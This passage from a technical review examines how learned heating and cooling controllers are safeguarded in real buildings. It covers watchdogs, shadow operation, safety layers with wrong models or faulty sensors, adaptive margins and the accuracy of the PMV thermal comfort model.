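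The floor's main strength was that it didn't depend on anything the controller learned. The RL controller updated its model of the house every night, and its estimate of the heat gained from sunshine drifted below zero, as if the sun cooled the house. A predictive filter that shared this model would have planned with the same error.

### What happens when the connection fails

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, tested RL for cooling in a 23 m² office in Dübendorf. Chilled water ran through the ceiling, and every five minutes the controller set the valve anywhere from closed to fully open. It had to keep the office between 22 and 24 °C during working hours in July and August 2023. Compared with a rule-based controller, it reduced temperature violations by 68% and used about the same energy on average.

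The size of that improvement is uncertain. The rule-based controller ran for only six days, from 24 to 29 June, and the researchers adjusted each day's violations for the weather with a simple ratio that doubles them on a day with half the average sunshine. One or two cloudy days could therefore noticeably change the baseline. Between the two main RL periods, the building's operators also lowered the water temperature from 19 to 18 °C, which raised the available cooling from about 600 to 750 W.

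The main safeguard was a watchdog, a signal that the remote computer had to switch between true and false every 30 seconds to keep control of the valve. If the learned controller failed or lost its connection, the building's default controller took over. A watchdog does not detect poor decisions, so a learned controller that closed the valve on a hot day would have kept control as long as it kept sending the signal.

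The controller's narrow authority also limited the harm from poor decisions. It could not change the water temperature, so it could not increase the risk of condensation by chilling the ceiling below 18 °C. Its most extreme choices were to supply all of the available cooling or none. This narrow authority also limited how well it could protect comfort. On three hot days in August, the office rose about 0.5 °C above the band late in the day, even with the valve almost fully open.

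The watchdog mattered because connections did fail. Silvestri and colleagues excluded every day with 2.5 hours or more of lost connection, and several days late in the trial were far above that threshold. The default controller ran the office while the connection was down. Excluding those days makes sense for measuring the learned controller, but they were the days when the fallback was most active, so the results do not show how comfortable the office was under the complete system.

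The Indiana house had similar trouble. Failures of outside software or the measurement system interrupted the RL controller five times, for about seven days in total, and each repair took a student between half a day and two days. The heat pump kept its own controls, so during an interruption it missed changes to the temperature target but still ran under control. Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. A barrier function or predictive filter would not help with such a fault if it ran on the same disconnected computer.

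### Staying close to past behaviour

Another approach is to train the controller only on records of the old one and discourage it from departing far from what those records contain. In *Safe HVAC Control via Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Balaji and colleagues (2022) tested a method of this kind, called batch RL, in a university building in California. They trained the controller on a year of records from 15 rooms. It set the target temperature and airflow in three rooms for about a week in total, in tests between 28 September and 19 October 2021. They assumed summer clothing, so the trial provides little evidence about heating in cold weather.

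The new method used 16.7% less energy than the building's rule-based control. The baseline came from five past weeks with similar outdoor temperatures, and the researchers calculated each room's energy use from heat-transfer equations instead of metering it. Predicted comfort was worse. On a scale where 0 is neutral and anything within 0.5 of it counts as comfortable, the average distance from neutral was 0.31, compared with 0.163 under the rule-based control.

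The "safe" in the paper's title refers to this way of learning, and the paper describes no separate check on the controller's set points. The trial shows that the method is a weak substitute for such a check. Liu and colleagues ran three other batch RL methods in the same building, all designed to avoid actions that the records do not support. Two of them averaged more than 0.6 from neutral, outside the comfortable range, and one of these used 81% more energy than the old rules. Staying near past actions makes bizarre actions less likely, but a series of actions that are each familiar can still leave a room uncomfortable.

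Trials in a few rooms of a larger building also often overestimate savings (*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, 2026). One likely reason is that neighbouring rooms provide part of the heating or cooling. In the Swiss office, the temperature dropped sharply one afternoon when someone opened the door to a cooler room, and the controller closed its valve. The office's meter would have recorded a saving, although the cooling came from next door. Heat exchange with neighbouring rooms can also hide a poor controller's failures.

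### Checks in the building's own control system

The largest deployments are also for cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that began in 2016 by recommending settings, which staff at Google's data centres then applied. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly. ITWeb, a technology news site that quotes the announcement, lists the main safeguards. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the action predicted to use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then verified the action, and operators supervised throughout.

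Google reported a saving of 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed RL, because it may have been a form of predictive control. The label matters little for safety, since the networks had learned from data in either case and their outputs needed the same checks.

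*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project in much more detail. The researchers adapted the data-centre method to two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In each three-month test, the learned controller and the existing rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, which makes this the most careful comparison of the trials described here. The learned controller used 9% less energy than the rule-based one on the campus and 13% less in the complex, and kept within the managers' limits about as often.

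The controller chose among up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings every five minutes. It first removed any that broke one of 59 fixed limits on the settings themselves. It then removed those that would probably break one of 24 limits on measured quantities such as temperatures and flows. For this second check, a group of neural networks predicted each quantity, and an action passed only if

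average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious the check is. Suppose a water temperature must stay below 8 °C, the networks predict 7.6 °C on average with a spread of 0.3 °C, and α is 2. The cautious estimate is 8.2 °C, so the controller discards the action.

The check on the 59 limits is much stronger than the check on the 24, because the 59 concern the command alone and software can enforce them exactly. The 24 limits hold only if the networks predict correctly, and Luo and colleagues say they found it impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements. The old rules had rarely varied the proposed settings, so the data contained little evidence of their effects, and the predictions of early networks often did not depend on them at all. A check built on such a network passes or rejects all actions alike. The engineers discovered the fault by testing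 whether the predictions matched known relationships, such as the extra energy it takes to run too many chillers when demand is low.

The number of running chillers could change at most once every two hours, to prevent frequent starts, but the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. Fixed rules therefore chose the number of chillers, and the networks controlled the rest. This solves the same problem as a shield with a minimum off time, but it relies on engineers' rules and past data instead of a proof.

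The building management system remained in charge of the equipment. It could change commands that failed its safety checks, and the engineers had modified it so that it could switch back safely to its normal rules. This fallback was needed because the limits sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action. The conflicts arose because the facility managers had never had to write their limits down so precisely, not because of extreme weather. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the learned controller handed control back to the existing rules when it had no safe action. The engineers then worked with Trane, which supplied the building controls, to find and relax the conflicting limits.

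### Running in shadow first

Google moved in stages from recommendations to direct control. A more cautious first stage is shadow operation, in which the learned controller receives live measurements and records the commands it would give, without sending them to the equipment.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a controller for chilled-water valves in a hotel, so this too is a cooling system. It has run in shadow on 104 air-conditioning units since 19 September 2026. The paper states that it has not established any effect on comfort or energy in a real building. What it offers is a detailed design for a handover, with protections that contain no learned parts:

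- A valve may move by at most 10 percentage points in each five-minute cycle.
- After a move it holds its position for three cycles, and it ignores changes of less than 2 points.
- A unit can move from shadow to active control after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or if an operator approves it.
- An active unit returns to shadow automatically if its measured violation rate reaches 60%.
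- The software sends commands only to units that a separate register lists as live.

The first two rules limit how quickly and how often a valve moves, which protects the valve and avoids sudden changes in the water supply. They do not guarantee comfort, because a controller can still shut off the cooling on a hot day by closing a valve in ten permitted steps and leaving it closed. They can also delay cooling to an overheating room, since fully opening a closed valve takes ten cycles, or 50 minutes, and about three times as long if the valve must hold after every step.

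Only the demotion rule responds to how well the controller performs, and its threshold is loose. If "violation" means a room outside its comfort limits, as it does elsewhere in the paper, a learned controller could leave a room uncomfortable more than half the time and still keep control of the unit. The threshold may reflect the hotel's existing performance. In a simulation of one unit, the hotel's recorded control gave violations 57% of the time and the learned controller 42%. On those figures, the rule would demote a controller that did worse than the old one, but it would not ensure a comfortable room.

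Shadow operation is good at finding faults in software and data. In the hotel, fans were off in 23% of the readings from one type of unit, although the training data had shown them as always on. Tests also caught a labelling fault that made 78 of the 104 units report that they were active while the software still withheld their commands. This is a good reason to keep the permission to act separate from the controller's status reports.

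Shadow records cannot show what would happen after the learned controller's own actions, because the old controller keeps correcting the room. Suppose the old controller holds the example room at 21 °C with 0 °C outside, and every hour the learned one proposes switching the heating off. Each proposal alone would leave the room at 20.58 °C, so a month of records would contain no predicted violation of a 20 °C limit. With the learned controller in charge, the room would fall below 20 °C in the third hour.

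The next stage therefore has to be a trial with real control, and Ali and colleagues plan one that alternates between controllers from day to day. They calculate from the errors of their energy baseline that measuring a 10% saving to within half its value, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months. By that standard, the one-week tests in California and the six baseline days in Switzerland were far too short to establish modest savings, let alone a low rate of failure.

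### How much of this tests a formal safety layer?

None of these trials protected comfort with a shield, a barrier function or a predictive safety filter. The check on measured quantities in the chiller plants is the closest, since it predicts the consequences of each action before allowing it, but its predictions come from neural networks that themselves need checking. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* tested a projection layer on a real home energy system, but the layer covered only electrical limits.

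The evidence for simpler protections is stronger, though it comes more from failures than from measured benefits. When connections failed in the Swiss office and the Indiana house, the existing controls were available to keep the equipment running. When conflicting limits left the chiller controller with no permitted action, the building had working rules to fall back on. Each controller also had narrow authority, which limited the damage it could do and left the manufacturer's protections and any interlocks in place. Installers can copy all of these measures without a model of the building.

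How much each measure contributed is unknown. No trial switched off a safeguard to measure its effect, which would be hard to justify in an occupied building, and Luo and colleagues say their tests were too short to assess their measures separately. Expert attention especially complicates the comparison, because engineers watched these systems closely, repaired them and adjusted their limits during the trials, and an ordinary house would not have that support. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that even one day of an engineer's time to set up a home could cost more than $1,000, equal to several years of energy savings. A heating controller sold in large numbers would therefore have to rely on its automatic protections far more than any of the controllers in these trials did.

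## What happens when the layer's model or measurements are wrong?

A safety layer with a wrong model can approve an action that leaves the room cold. If the layer measures the room again every hour, it can correct most of the error by ordering more heat, but only while the heat pump has spare capacity. A faulty thermometer is harder to deal with, because the layer then holds the room at the wrong temperature and records no violation. Engineers can widen the layer's margins, calibrate them from past errors, update the model from new data, or monitor the building for departures from the model. These remedies use extra energy or depend on further assumptions.

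### A heat pump weaker than its model

Suppose the example heat pump delivers 25% less heat than the layer's model assumes, so the room gets 6 kW when the layer orders 8 kW. The learned controller always proposes switching off, and a one-step filter orders just enough heat to keep the predicted temperature at 20 °C.

At −5 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the filter commands 5 kW, but only 3.75 kW reaches the room, which cools to 19.88 °C. At the next reading, the filter responds to the lower temperature by commanding 6.2 kW. After a few more hours the room settles near 19.83 °C, where the filter commands 6.6 kW and the room receives 5 kW, enough to replace the heat it loses. The delivered heat is a quarter less than the model assumes, but the room is only 0.17 K too cold, which adds up to about 4 K h of violation a day. An integral term like the one in a PI controller would remove this remaining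 error.

Most of this protection comes from measuring again every hour. If the filter fixed its orders a day ahead, it would order 5 kW every hour, and the room would be at 17.6 °C after 24 hours.

At −12 °C the same error does more harm. According to the model, holding 20 °C takes 6.4 kW of the pump's 8 kW, so the filter accepts a start at 20.0 °C. A predictive filter would accept it too. Its forecast gave warning of the earlier cold spell, but here its model shows a pump that can hold the room indefinitely. The real pump supplies at most 6 kW, which is enough to hold only 18 °C. Ten hours at full power from a start at 20 °C end at

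18 + 2 × 0.98¹⁰ = 19.63 °C

The one-step filter does slightly worse and ends at 19.53 °C, because it takes two hours to work up to full power. To finish the ten hours at 20 °C, the room has to start at

18 + 2 ÷ 0.98¹⁰ = 20.45 °C

Feedback therefore corrects for a model error only while the pump has spare heating power. At −5 °C the weak pump can supply 1 kW more than the room needs. At −12 °C it has no spare power, so an integral term would only increase the heating command beyond what the pump can deliver. Each 1% loss of capacity raises the lowest outdoor temperature at which the pump can keep the room warm by 0.4 K, so a 25% loss raises it from −20 °C to −10 °C. Between those two temperatures, the layer approves starting states from which the real pump cannot keep the room warm.

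### Faulty readings

A thermometer that reads 1 K too high causes a larger violation at −5 °C than the weak heat pump does. The one-step filter keeps the reading at 20.02 °C while the room is at 19.02 °C, which adds up to 23.5 K h of violation a day that the layer does not record.

Comparing predictions with readings hardly helps to detect a constant thermometer bias, because the bias shifts the readings before and after each step by the same amount, and the model mostly predicts changes. With such a bias, the model predicts 20.00 °C and the thermometer shows 20.02 °C, a discrepancy too small to notice. The weak heat pump produced a discrepancy of 0.17 K, eight times as large, although it left the room much closer to the limit. A stuck thermometer is easier to catch. If it always shows 20.5 °C, the filter sets the heating power to 0.1 kW every hour and the room falls to 10.9 °C within a day,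 but the fault is detectable because the model predicts a drop of 0.5 K each hour and the readings never change.

The control loop can also hide a fault. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work by Chahine and Noura on biased temperature sensors, in which the loop could mask the signs of the fault or shift them elsewhere. In the example room, the biased thermometer's reading looks normal, but the pump uses 4% less heat than the model expects, which is a sign of the fault.

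A second thermometer would reveal the bias directly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a method that compares each sensor's reading with the others' at the same moment, and note that it needs redundant sensors. Many buildings don't have them because the usual American standard requires only one temperature sensor per zone.

Two working sensors can also disagree because they measure different air. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* describes an occupied house where the learned controller used the temperature of the air returning to the heating and cooling unit, while the thermostat that carried out its set points used its own coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the equipment before the return air reached the target. The house then used less energy than the controller had predicted, and the controller learned from misleading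 data about the effect of its commands.

In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) measured how bad readings affect a learned controller that has no separate safety layer. They simulated cooling in California in August, with a band of 19 to 24 °C, and replaced some of the readings with random values between 10 and 40 °C. In their remedy, one neural network estimates the current temperature from the last 20 minutes of readings, outdoor temperatures and commands, and a second network selects either the estimate or the sensor reading.

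| | Violations, one-zone building | Energy cost | Violations, worst of four zones | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.08% | 250 | 1.4% | 258 |
| 80% of readings faulty | 11.2% | 223 | 59.6% | 188 |
| 80% faulty, with the remedy | 0.2% | 270 | 4.1% | 321 |

The faults lowered the energy cost by 27% in the four-zone building, so an owner who looked only at the bills would have seen an improvement. The remedy restored most of the comfort, but the energy cost in that building was then 24% higher than without faults, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the remedy maintains energy efficiency. The remedy also worked less well when faults lasted several minutes. With five-minute faults, one of the four zones was still outside the band 18% of the time.

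Both fault patterns insert wildly inaccurate values. A steady error of 1 K is a different problem, because an estimate computed from the biased thermometer's own past readings would largely reproduce the bias. Xu and colleagues note that bias and slow drift cause over a quarter of the faults in one common type of air-supply unit.

### Open windows, wrong forecasts and ageing equipment

Suppose an open window triples the example room's heat loss while it is −5 °C outside. The room then loses 15 kW, almost twice what even a fully working pump can supply, and cools from 20 °C to 19.3 °C in an hour with the pump at full power. No safety layer can prevent this drop, but the room is back above 20 °C within three hours of someone closing the window.

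In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) tested a model predictive controller with a budget for temperature violations in an occupied Swiss house. On about the fourth day of one six-day run, an occupant opened a window and the temperature dropped briefly. The run still ended within its budget, with the house an average of 0.11 K below its lower limit against an allowance of 0.12 K.

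A wrong forecast has a similar effect to a weak heat pump. If the forecast includes 2 kW of heat from sunshine that never arrives, the room settles at 19.8 °C. Once the forecast is right again, returning to 20 °C within an hour takes 7 kW at −5 °C, which a pump in good condition can supply. At −15 °C it would take 9 kW, which is more than the pump can supply, so the recovery takes two hours.

Forecasts can also be wrong in the other direction, leaving a room too warm. In a simulated week in *Centralized Model Predictive Control Strategy for Thermal Comfort and Residential Energy Management* (2019), the controller heated a zone because it expected a cloudy day, but the sun came out and the temperature deviated by almost 2 °C. A layer can respond to overheating only by turning the heat off, and a warm concrete floor keeps releasing heat for hours afterwards.

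Ageing affects a house more gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a learned controller on simulated versions of a house with poorer insulation and other degraded properties. The controller preserved comfort but used more energy in every degraded version, as the one-room model predicts for a heat pump with spare capacity. Wear may therefore raise the owner's bills for years before there is a night cold enough that the heat pump can't keep the room warm.

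### Wider margins

The simplest remedy is to aim for a temperature slightly above the limit. With the weak pump at −5 °C, a target of 20.17 °C keeps the room at 20 °C.

A robust layer sets the margin more systematically. The designer states how wrong the model may be, for example that the pump delivers between 75% and 100% of its rated heat, and the layer permits only actions that keep the room within its limit even in the worst case. The states from which this is possible form a robust set. In mild weather, if the pump actually delivers its full rated heat, the room settles at 20.13 °C and uses only 0.5% more heat than necessary.

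In cold weather the robust layer needs a much larger margin, because the margin grows with the length of the cold spell. At −12 °C, the room must start at 20.45 °C to get through ten hours, at 21.25 °C for a day and at 23.3 °C for two days. Below −10 °C, no temperature in the band is safe indefinitely under the robust layer's assumptions. The layer would therefore preheat the house before cold spells that a fully working pump could handle without preheating, and would classify a long cold spell as infeasible. If the pump has actually lost 30% of its capacity, it is outside the stated range and the guarantee no longer holds.

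### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction takes the size of the margin from data, so the designer doesn't have to guess a worst case. It works like this:

1. Fit the model to one stretch of data and set another stretch aside.
2. At each time in the second stretch, predict the temperature one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and record how far each prediction was from the reading.
3. For each number of steps ahead, sort the errors and use a high one as the margin. With 480 errors, a 98% margin is the 471st smallest.

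The method covers model error, sensor noise and forecast error together, whatever the shape of their distribution, but it assumes that future errors will resemble those in the calibration data. Suppose the engineer calibrates the example layer during a week at −5 °C with the weak pump. The ten-hour-ahead error is 1.51 K, because the pump delivers 1.66 kW less than ordered. At full power in colder weather, the shortfall is 2 kW and the error grows to 1.83 K. A predictive filter with margins from the −5 °C week would accept a start at 20.06 °C before ten hours at −12 °C, although the room would need to start at 20.45 °C. A constant thermometer bias would hardly appear in the calibration errors.

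Shi and Jones calibrated their margins on five days of data and tested them in the simulated Brussels house. Tripling the sensor noise from 0.1 to 0.3 °C and switching to poor weather forecasts left the average violation almost unchanged but raised energy use by 4%. Their controller also responds to violations as they happen, relaxing the temperature limits while the house is under its Kelvin-hour budget and restoring the full margin once the budget is used up. Like the bounds in constrained RL, this method controls only the average violation.

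An earlier controller by Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, adjusts the margin itself. Its target is the share of time steps in which the temperature may be outside the band. At each step it updates a number a:

new a = a + η × (target − v), where v is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise

The margin then covers a share 1 − a of the past errors. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, one violation lowers a by 0.095 and each step without one raises it by 0.005, so offsetting one violation takes 19 such steps, or nearly five hours. If a falls to zero, a backup controller takes over.

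Shi and colleagues prove that the long-run share of violations will not exceed the target, whatever the distribution of the errors. The proof requires that the backup controller would meet the target if left running for long enough. They consider this a mild condition because designers give heating and cooling systems enough capacity, which is usually true of a sound heat pump. But in a long spell at −12 °C, the weak pump cannot supply enough heat for even the backup controller to hold 20 °C, so the guarantee fails for the same reason feedback did.

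In their tests, tighter limits increased energy use. During the coldest fortnight, the Brussels house was outside the comfort limit in 19.9% of steps when the controller had no margin. A target of 1.25% reduced this to 1.1% and used 4.5% more energy. The same change increased energy use by 6.5% in a simulated school and 9.6% in a simulated office. The share of steps outside the limit is a poor measure of how cold the rooms became: at a target of 5%, the violations came to 0.03 K h in the house and 0.88 K h in the school.

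The controller also ran in a campus building between May and August 2024. With a target violation rate of 5%, it met the target exactly over several summer days and used 20.5% less energy than the default controller, which had no violations. None of the tests took place in winter, when a shortage of heating power would have mattered.

### Learning the constraint model

A layer can also correct its model from new data. In the example room, if 5 kW of heat is ordered for an hour and the room ends up 0.125 K colder than predicted, this suggests that the pump is delivering only 75% of the ordered heat. With sensor noise of 0.1 °C, one such hour is weak evidence, so the layer needs data from many hours. The pump must be running during those hours, because its capacity can't be estimated from data collected while it is idle.

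*An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) describes a layer of this kind, built as a successor to SafeFallback. The simulated site has a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, hot-water storage, a battery, solar panels and a wind turbine. The main constraint is that the heat supplied must equal the heat demanded. To check this, the layer must predict how much heat each machine will deliver for a given command, and the designer's formulas for this are only approximate.

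The new layer first projects the learned controller's proposal to the nearest allowed action. If that action is too far from the proposal, it uses a simple priority rule for the machines instead, on the grounds that a correction that large is unlikely to give a good result. In the adaptive version, each uncertain formula has two parts:

heat delivered = designer's formula + learned correction

The correction is a small neural network that the layer retrains weekly in the first month and monthly after that. Ceusters and colleagues used corrections only for the heat pump and the hot-water storage, where the formulas were least accurate. Over two simulated years, the average error fell from 3.64% to 1.14% for the heat pump and from 4.18% to 2.21% for the storage.

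Each controller was trained five times on ten simulated years. The score below combines energy cost, unmet heat demand and a penalty for unsafe proposals, and a higher score is better. The mismatch is the average gap between heat demanded and heat supplied, as a share of the range of demand.

| Method | Score after training | Heat mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| RL without a layer | 100.0% | 8.1% |
| Replacement by the fallback rule | 102.8% | 3.9% |
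| Projection | 103.4% | 2.3% |
| Projection with fallback | 103.2% | 2.4% |
| Projection with fallback and learned corrections | 104.9% | 2.5% |

The learned corrections gave the best score but did not improve the heat supply. The mismatch was 2.5%, compared with 2.3% for projection with the original, less accurate formulas. The paper's explanation is that the controllers save money by supplying as little heat as possible, so they push the system to the limit of what the layer permits and exploit any remaining error in its formulas.

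Errors in the layer's model are the main risk of learning the constraints. A correction can be accurate on average but wrong for some commands, and a controller trained to reduce energy costs is rewarded for finding those commands. If the learned formula overstates the heat pump's output at half load and understates it at full load, the controller will tend to run the pump at half load, where the layer counts heat that the building never receives. The formula's average error would then be smaller than its error in operation.

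Bad data are another risk. If the example layer had refitted its model to the hour when the window was open, the refitted model would have predicted that the heat pump can hold 20 °C only when it is warmer than 6.7 °C outside. A biased thermometer would also introduce its error into the correction. Ceusters and colleagues leave faulty and noisy measurements to future work.

The paper describes the constraints as guaranteed, but the guarantee covers only the layer's equations, not the heat the site receives. Part of the mismatch between the two arises because the simulation leaves out the fast controllers that would correct small errors on a real site. This omission affects all the methods alike, so it does not explain why better formulas failed to reduce the mismatch. The adaptive layer's score overtook that of plain projection only after about 17 simulated months. Before any training, the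 simple priority rule alone scored 97.2%, against 92.2% for the adaptive layer.

### Detecting a departure from the model

A layer can check its model as well as the controller's actions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier design with two monitors. The controller monitor checks each action against the model, as an ordinary safety layer does. The model monitor tests whether the real system still behaves as the model predicts.

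Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method for acting safely when nobody knows which model is right. The layer starts with several candidate models, each with a computer-checked proof that its controller monitor keeps the system safe if that model is accurate. At every step the layer:

1. discards each model that the last observation contradicts;
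2. permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining models;
3. lets the learned controller choose among them.

Suppose the example layer has two candidate models, one of a sound pump and one of a weak pump that delivers 75% of the heat ordered. When it is −5 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the layer must allow for the weak pump, so it orders at least 6.67 kW. An hour later the room is at 20.17 °C if the pump is sound and 20.00 °C if it is weak. With an accurate thermometer, the layer can then tell which pump it has, and either go back to ordering 5 kW if the pump is sound or start preheating before cold nights if it is weak. A second version of the method deliberately picks safe actions that will distinguish the models, so that the layer can drop unnecessary caution sooner. The layer by Yu and colleagues is less cautious because it relies on only one of the remaining models.

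Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the starting models is accurate and some action is always safe under all the models that remain. Both conditions can fail in the example room. At −12 °C and 20.0 °C, no order is safe if the pump is weak. And if the pump delivers 60%, the observations will eventually contradict both candidate models. When no models remain, every action counts as safe under all of them, so the algorithm as printed would permit any action. The proof excludes this case by assumption, but a designer has to provide for it, for example by handing control to a fallback controller and raising an alarm.

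The method was tested on simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration, much as lost capacity scales the heat pump's output. Over 1,000 training runs, it had no crashes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204. The starting set of models included the correct one, so the test confirms the theorem but doesn't show how the method would handle a fault that the designer did not foresee.

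### Repairing the model where it is wrong

Many heat pumps deliver less heat when it is very cold, so a single correction to the model's heating capacity would be too large on mild days and too small on cold ones. *Q-DASC* (Wang, 2026) divides the weather into a few regions by outdoor temperature and sunshine. In each region, the layer tests whether the prediction errors are larger than sensor noise would explain. If they are, it re-estimates the heating capacity from the data, staying closer to the original figure when the data are weak. It then replaces the learned controller's schedule with the nearest one that meets the comfort limits under the corrected model.

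Wang tested this on three simulated BOPTEST buildings, deliberately introducing errors by reducing the heating capacity in one or more weather regions. The figures are averages over 18 runs, with energy on a relative scale.

| Method | Steps in violation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model | 55.3% | not given |
| Wide margin | 38.3% | not given |
| One correction for all weather | 29.0% | 0.43 |
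| Learned controller without a layer | 26.0% | 0.50 |
| Randomised models, which assume low capacity everywhere | 1.2% | 0.63 |
| Local repair | 0.02% | 0.57 |
| Planner that knows the true capacity | 0.00% | 0.50 |

Local repair used about 10% less energy than randomised models and 14% more than the planner with perfect knowledge. The very high figures for trusting the model are partly due to the layer fixing a schedule a day ahead. In the example room, this accounted for the difference between 17.6 °C and 19.83 °C. It may also explain why a wide margin helped so little, since the error can grow larger than the margin over a whole day.

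One comparison suggests that a layer with a wrong model can be worse than no layer. In the commercial building, the learned controller alone was in violation in 20.5% of steps. When Wang added the projection without the repair, this rose to 86.1%. Extra heat cannot make a room colder, so the layer was probably cutting heat that the building needed. In the example room, a controller that had adapted to the weak pump would order 6.67 kW at −5 °C, which holds the room at 20 °C. According to the wrong model, the room would pass 22 °C within 14 hours, so a layer with that upper limit would reduce the heating.

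These results need caution because the manuscript is unfinished, with a placeholder for its first figure. It also reports that local repair left 5.2% of steps in violation in the commercial building, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.02% over three buildings that include a commercial one. That building alone would bring the average to at least 1.7%, and Wang does not explain the difference. The test also favours the method, because Wang inserted the kind of error the layer is built to find, a loss of capacity within weather regions. A biased thermometer or an open window would not fit that pattern.

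Even accurate repair cannot prevent every violation when the equipment is too weak. In another simulation, of cooling in Phoenix, local repair reduced violations from 52% to 13% of steps. The planner that knew the true capacity did no better, at 14%, because the equipment could not keep up with the heat.

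## What if the comfort limit itself is wrong?

A safety layer with an accurate model and working sensors can still leave people cold, because the limit it enforces may not suit them. Suppose the layer holds the example room at 20 °C all winter, but the occupant needs 22 °C. The room is then 2 K too cold for them at every hour, a total of 48 K h a day, yet the layer records no violation.

Unlike an error in predicting temperature, a wrong comfort limit doesn't show up in temperature readings, so the evidence has to come from the occupants. A weak heat pump eventually produces readings that disagree with the model, and a second thermometer reveals bias in the first. Improving the model can even make a wrong limit more harmful. If the engineer had added a 1 K margin because of uncertainty about the heat pump, the room would have been at 21 °C. With a better model, the margin might shrink to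 0.1 K, and the occupant would be colder.

### Where comfort limits come from

Many comfort limits go back to a model that the Danish researcher P. Ole Fanger published in 1970. It calculates a predicted mean vote (PMV), the average answer a large group of people would give if asked how warm they felt, on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). TU Delft's *Thermal Comfort Reader Comfort and Health in Buildings* explains that the model compares the heat a body produces with the heat it loses through skin, clothing and breath, and converts any surplus or deficit into a vote. The model needs six inputs: air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity.

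A second formula turns the vote into the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

This gives 5% at a vote of 0, about 10% at ±0.5 and 26% at ±1. To get a temperature band, a standards committee chooses an acceptable percentage, which fixes the range of votes. It then assumes values for clothing, activity, air speed and humidity, and solves for the temperatures that give those votes. Boerstra (2019) lists the winter bands in the European standard EN 16798-1, where category I is the strictest:

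| Category | Bedrooms | Open-plan offices |
|---|---|---|
| I | 21–25 °C | 21–23 °C |
| II | 20–25 °C | 20–24 °C |
| III | 18–25 °C | 19–25 °C |

All the bands in the table assume typical indoor winter clothing and light seated activity, so even the bedroom figures are for someone who is dressed and awake. In TU Delft's examples, a person sitting in office clothes is comfortable at 23 °C and a person doing physical work in the same clothes is comfortable at 15 °C, but no band in the table is wide enough to include both temperatures.

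### How well does the model predict comfort?

Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, compared the PMV model's predictions with people's reports in the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which combines more than 50 field studies from around the world. In 56,771 records with both a prediction and a vote, the prediction matched the vote on the seven-point scale 34% of the time, and the average error was about one point. In homes, the two matched only 25% of the time.

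About 41% of the people in these records felt neutral, so always predicting "neutral" would have been right more often than Fanger's model. That is a better benchmark than random guessing, which would be right 14% of the time. Cheung and colleagues also tried a model that used only air temperature. It was right 43% of the time, barely better than always predicting "neutral", and it counted everything from 18 to 30 °C as neutral, a range too wide to be useful for setting a heating limit.

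Fanger meant the model for group averages, so testing it on individuals is harsh. It does poorly on averages too, though. Cheung and colleagues found that

average reported vote = 0.41 × predicted vote + 0.16

The average person therefore reports about −0.7 when the model predicts −2 (cool), which is milder than "slightly cool". About three quarters of people found conditions acceptable when the model predicted cool or cold. When it predicted neutral, about a quarter found conditions unacceptable, instead of the expected 5%. A layer that kept the predicted vote near zero could thus use energy to heat rooms for people who would have accepted cooler ones, and still leave many others dissatisfied.

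Some of the error may come from the inputs, since researchers often had to estimate clothing and activity. Cheung and colleagues could not separate this from errors in the model. The distinction hardly matters for a heating controller, because it usually has even less information about what people are wearing and doing.

Later tests gave similar results. Tartarini's *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* reports that the versions of the model in the international and American standards are each right about a third of the time. It uses the same database as the earlier work, so it is not independent confirmation. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* used a separate Chinese database of 41,977 records and found that the model was right 41.2% of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling.

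These results also weaken some of the field evidence on learned controllers. The dissatisfaction figures for the Indiana house and the comfort scores for the California university building are predictions of this kind, not answers from the occupants. The three complaints in Indiana are better evidence of how people felt there.

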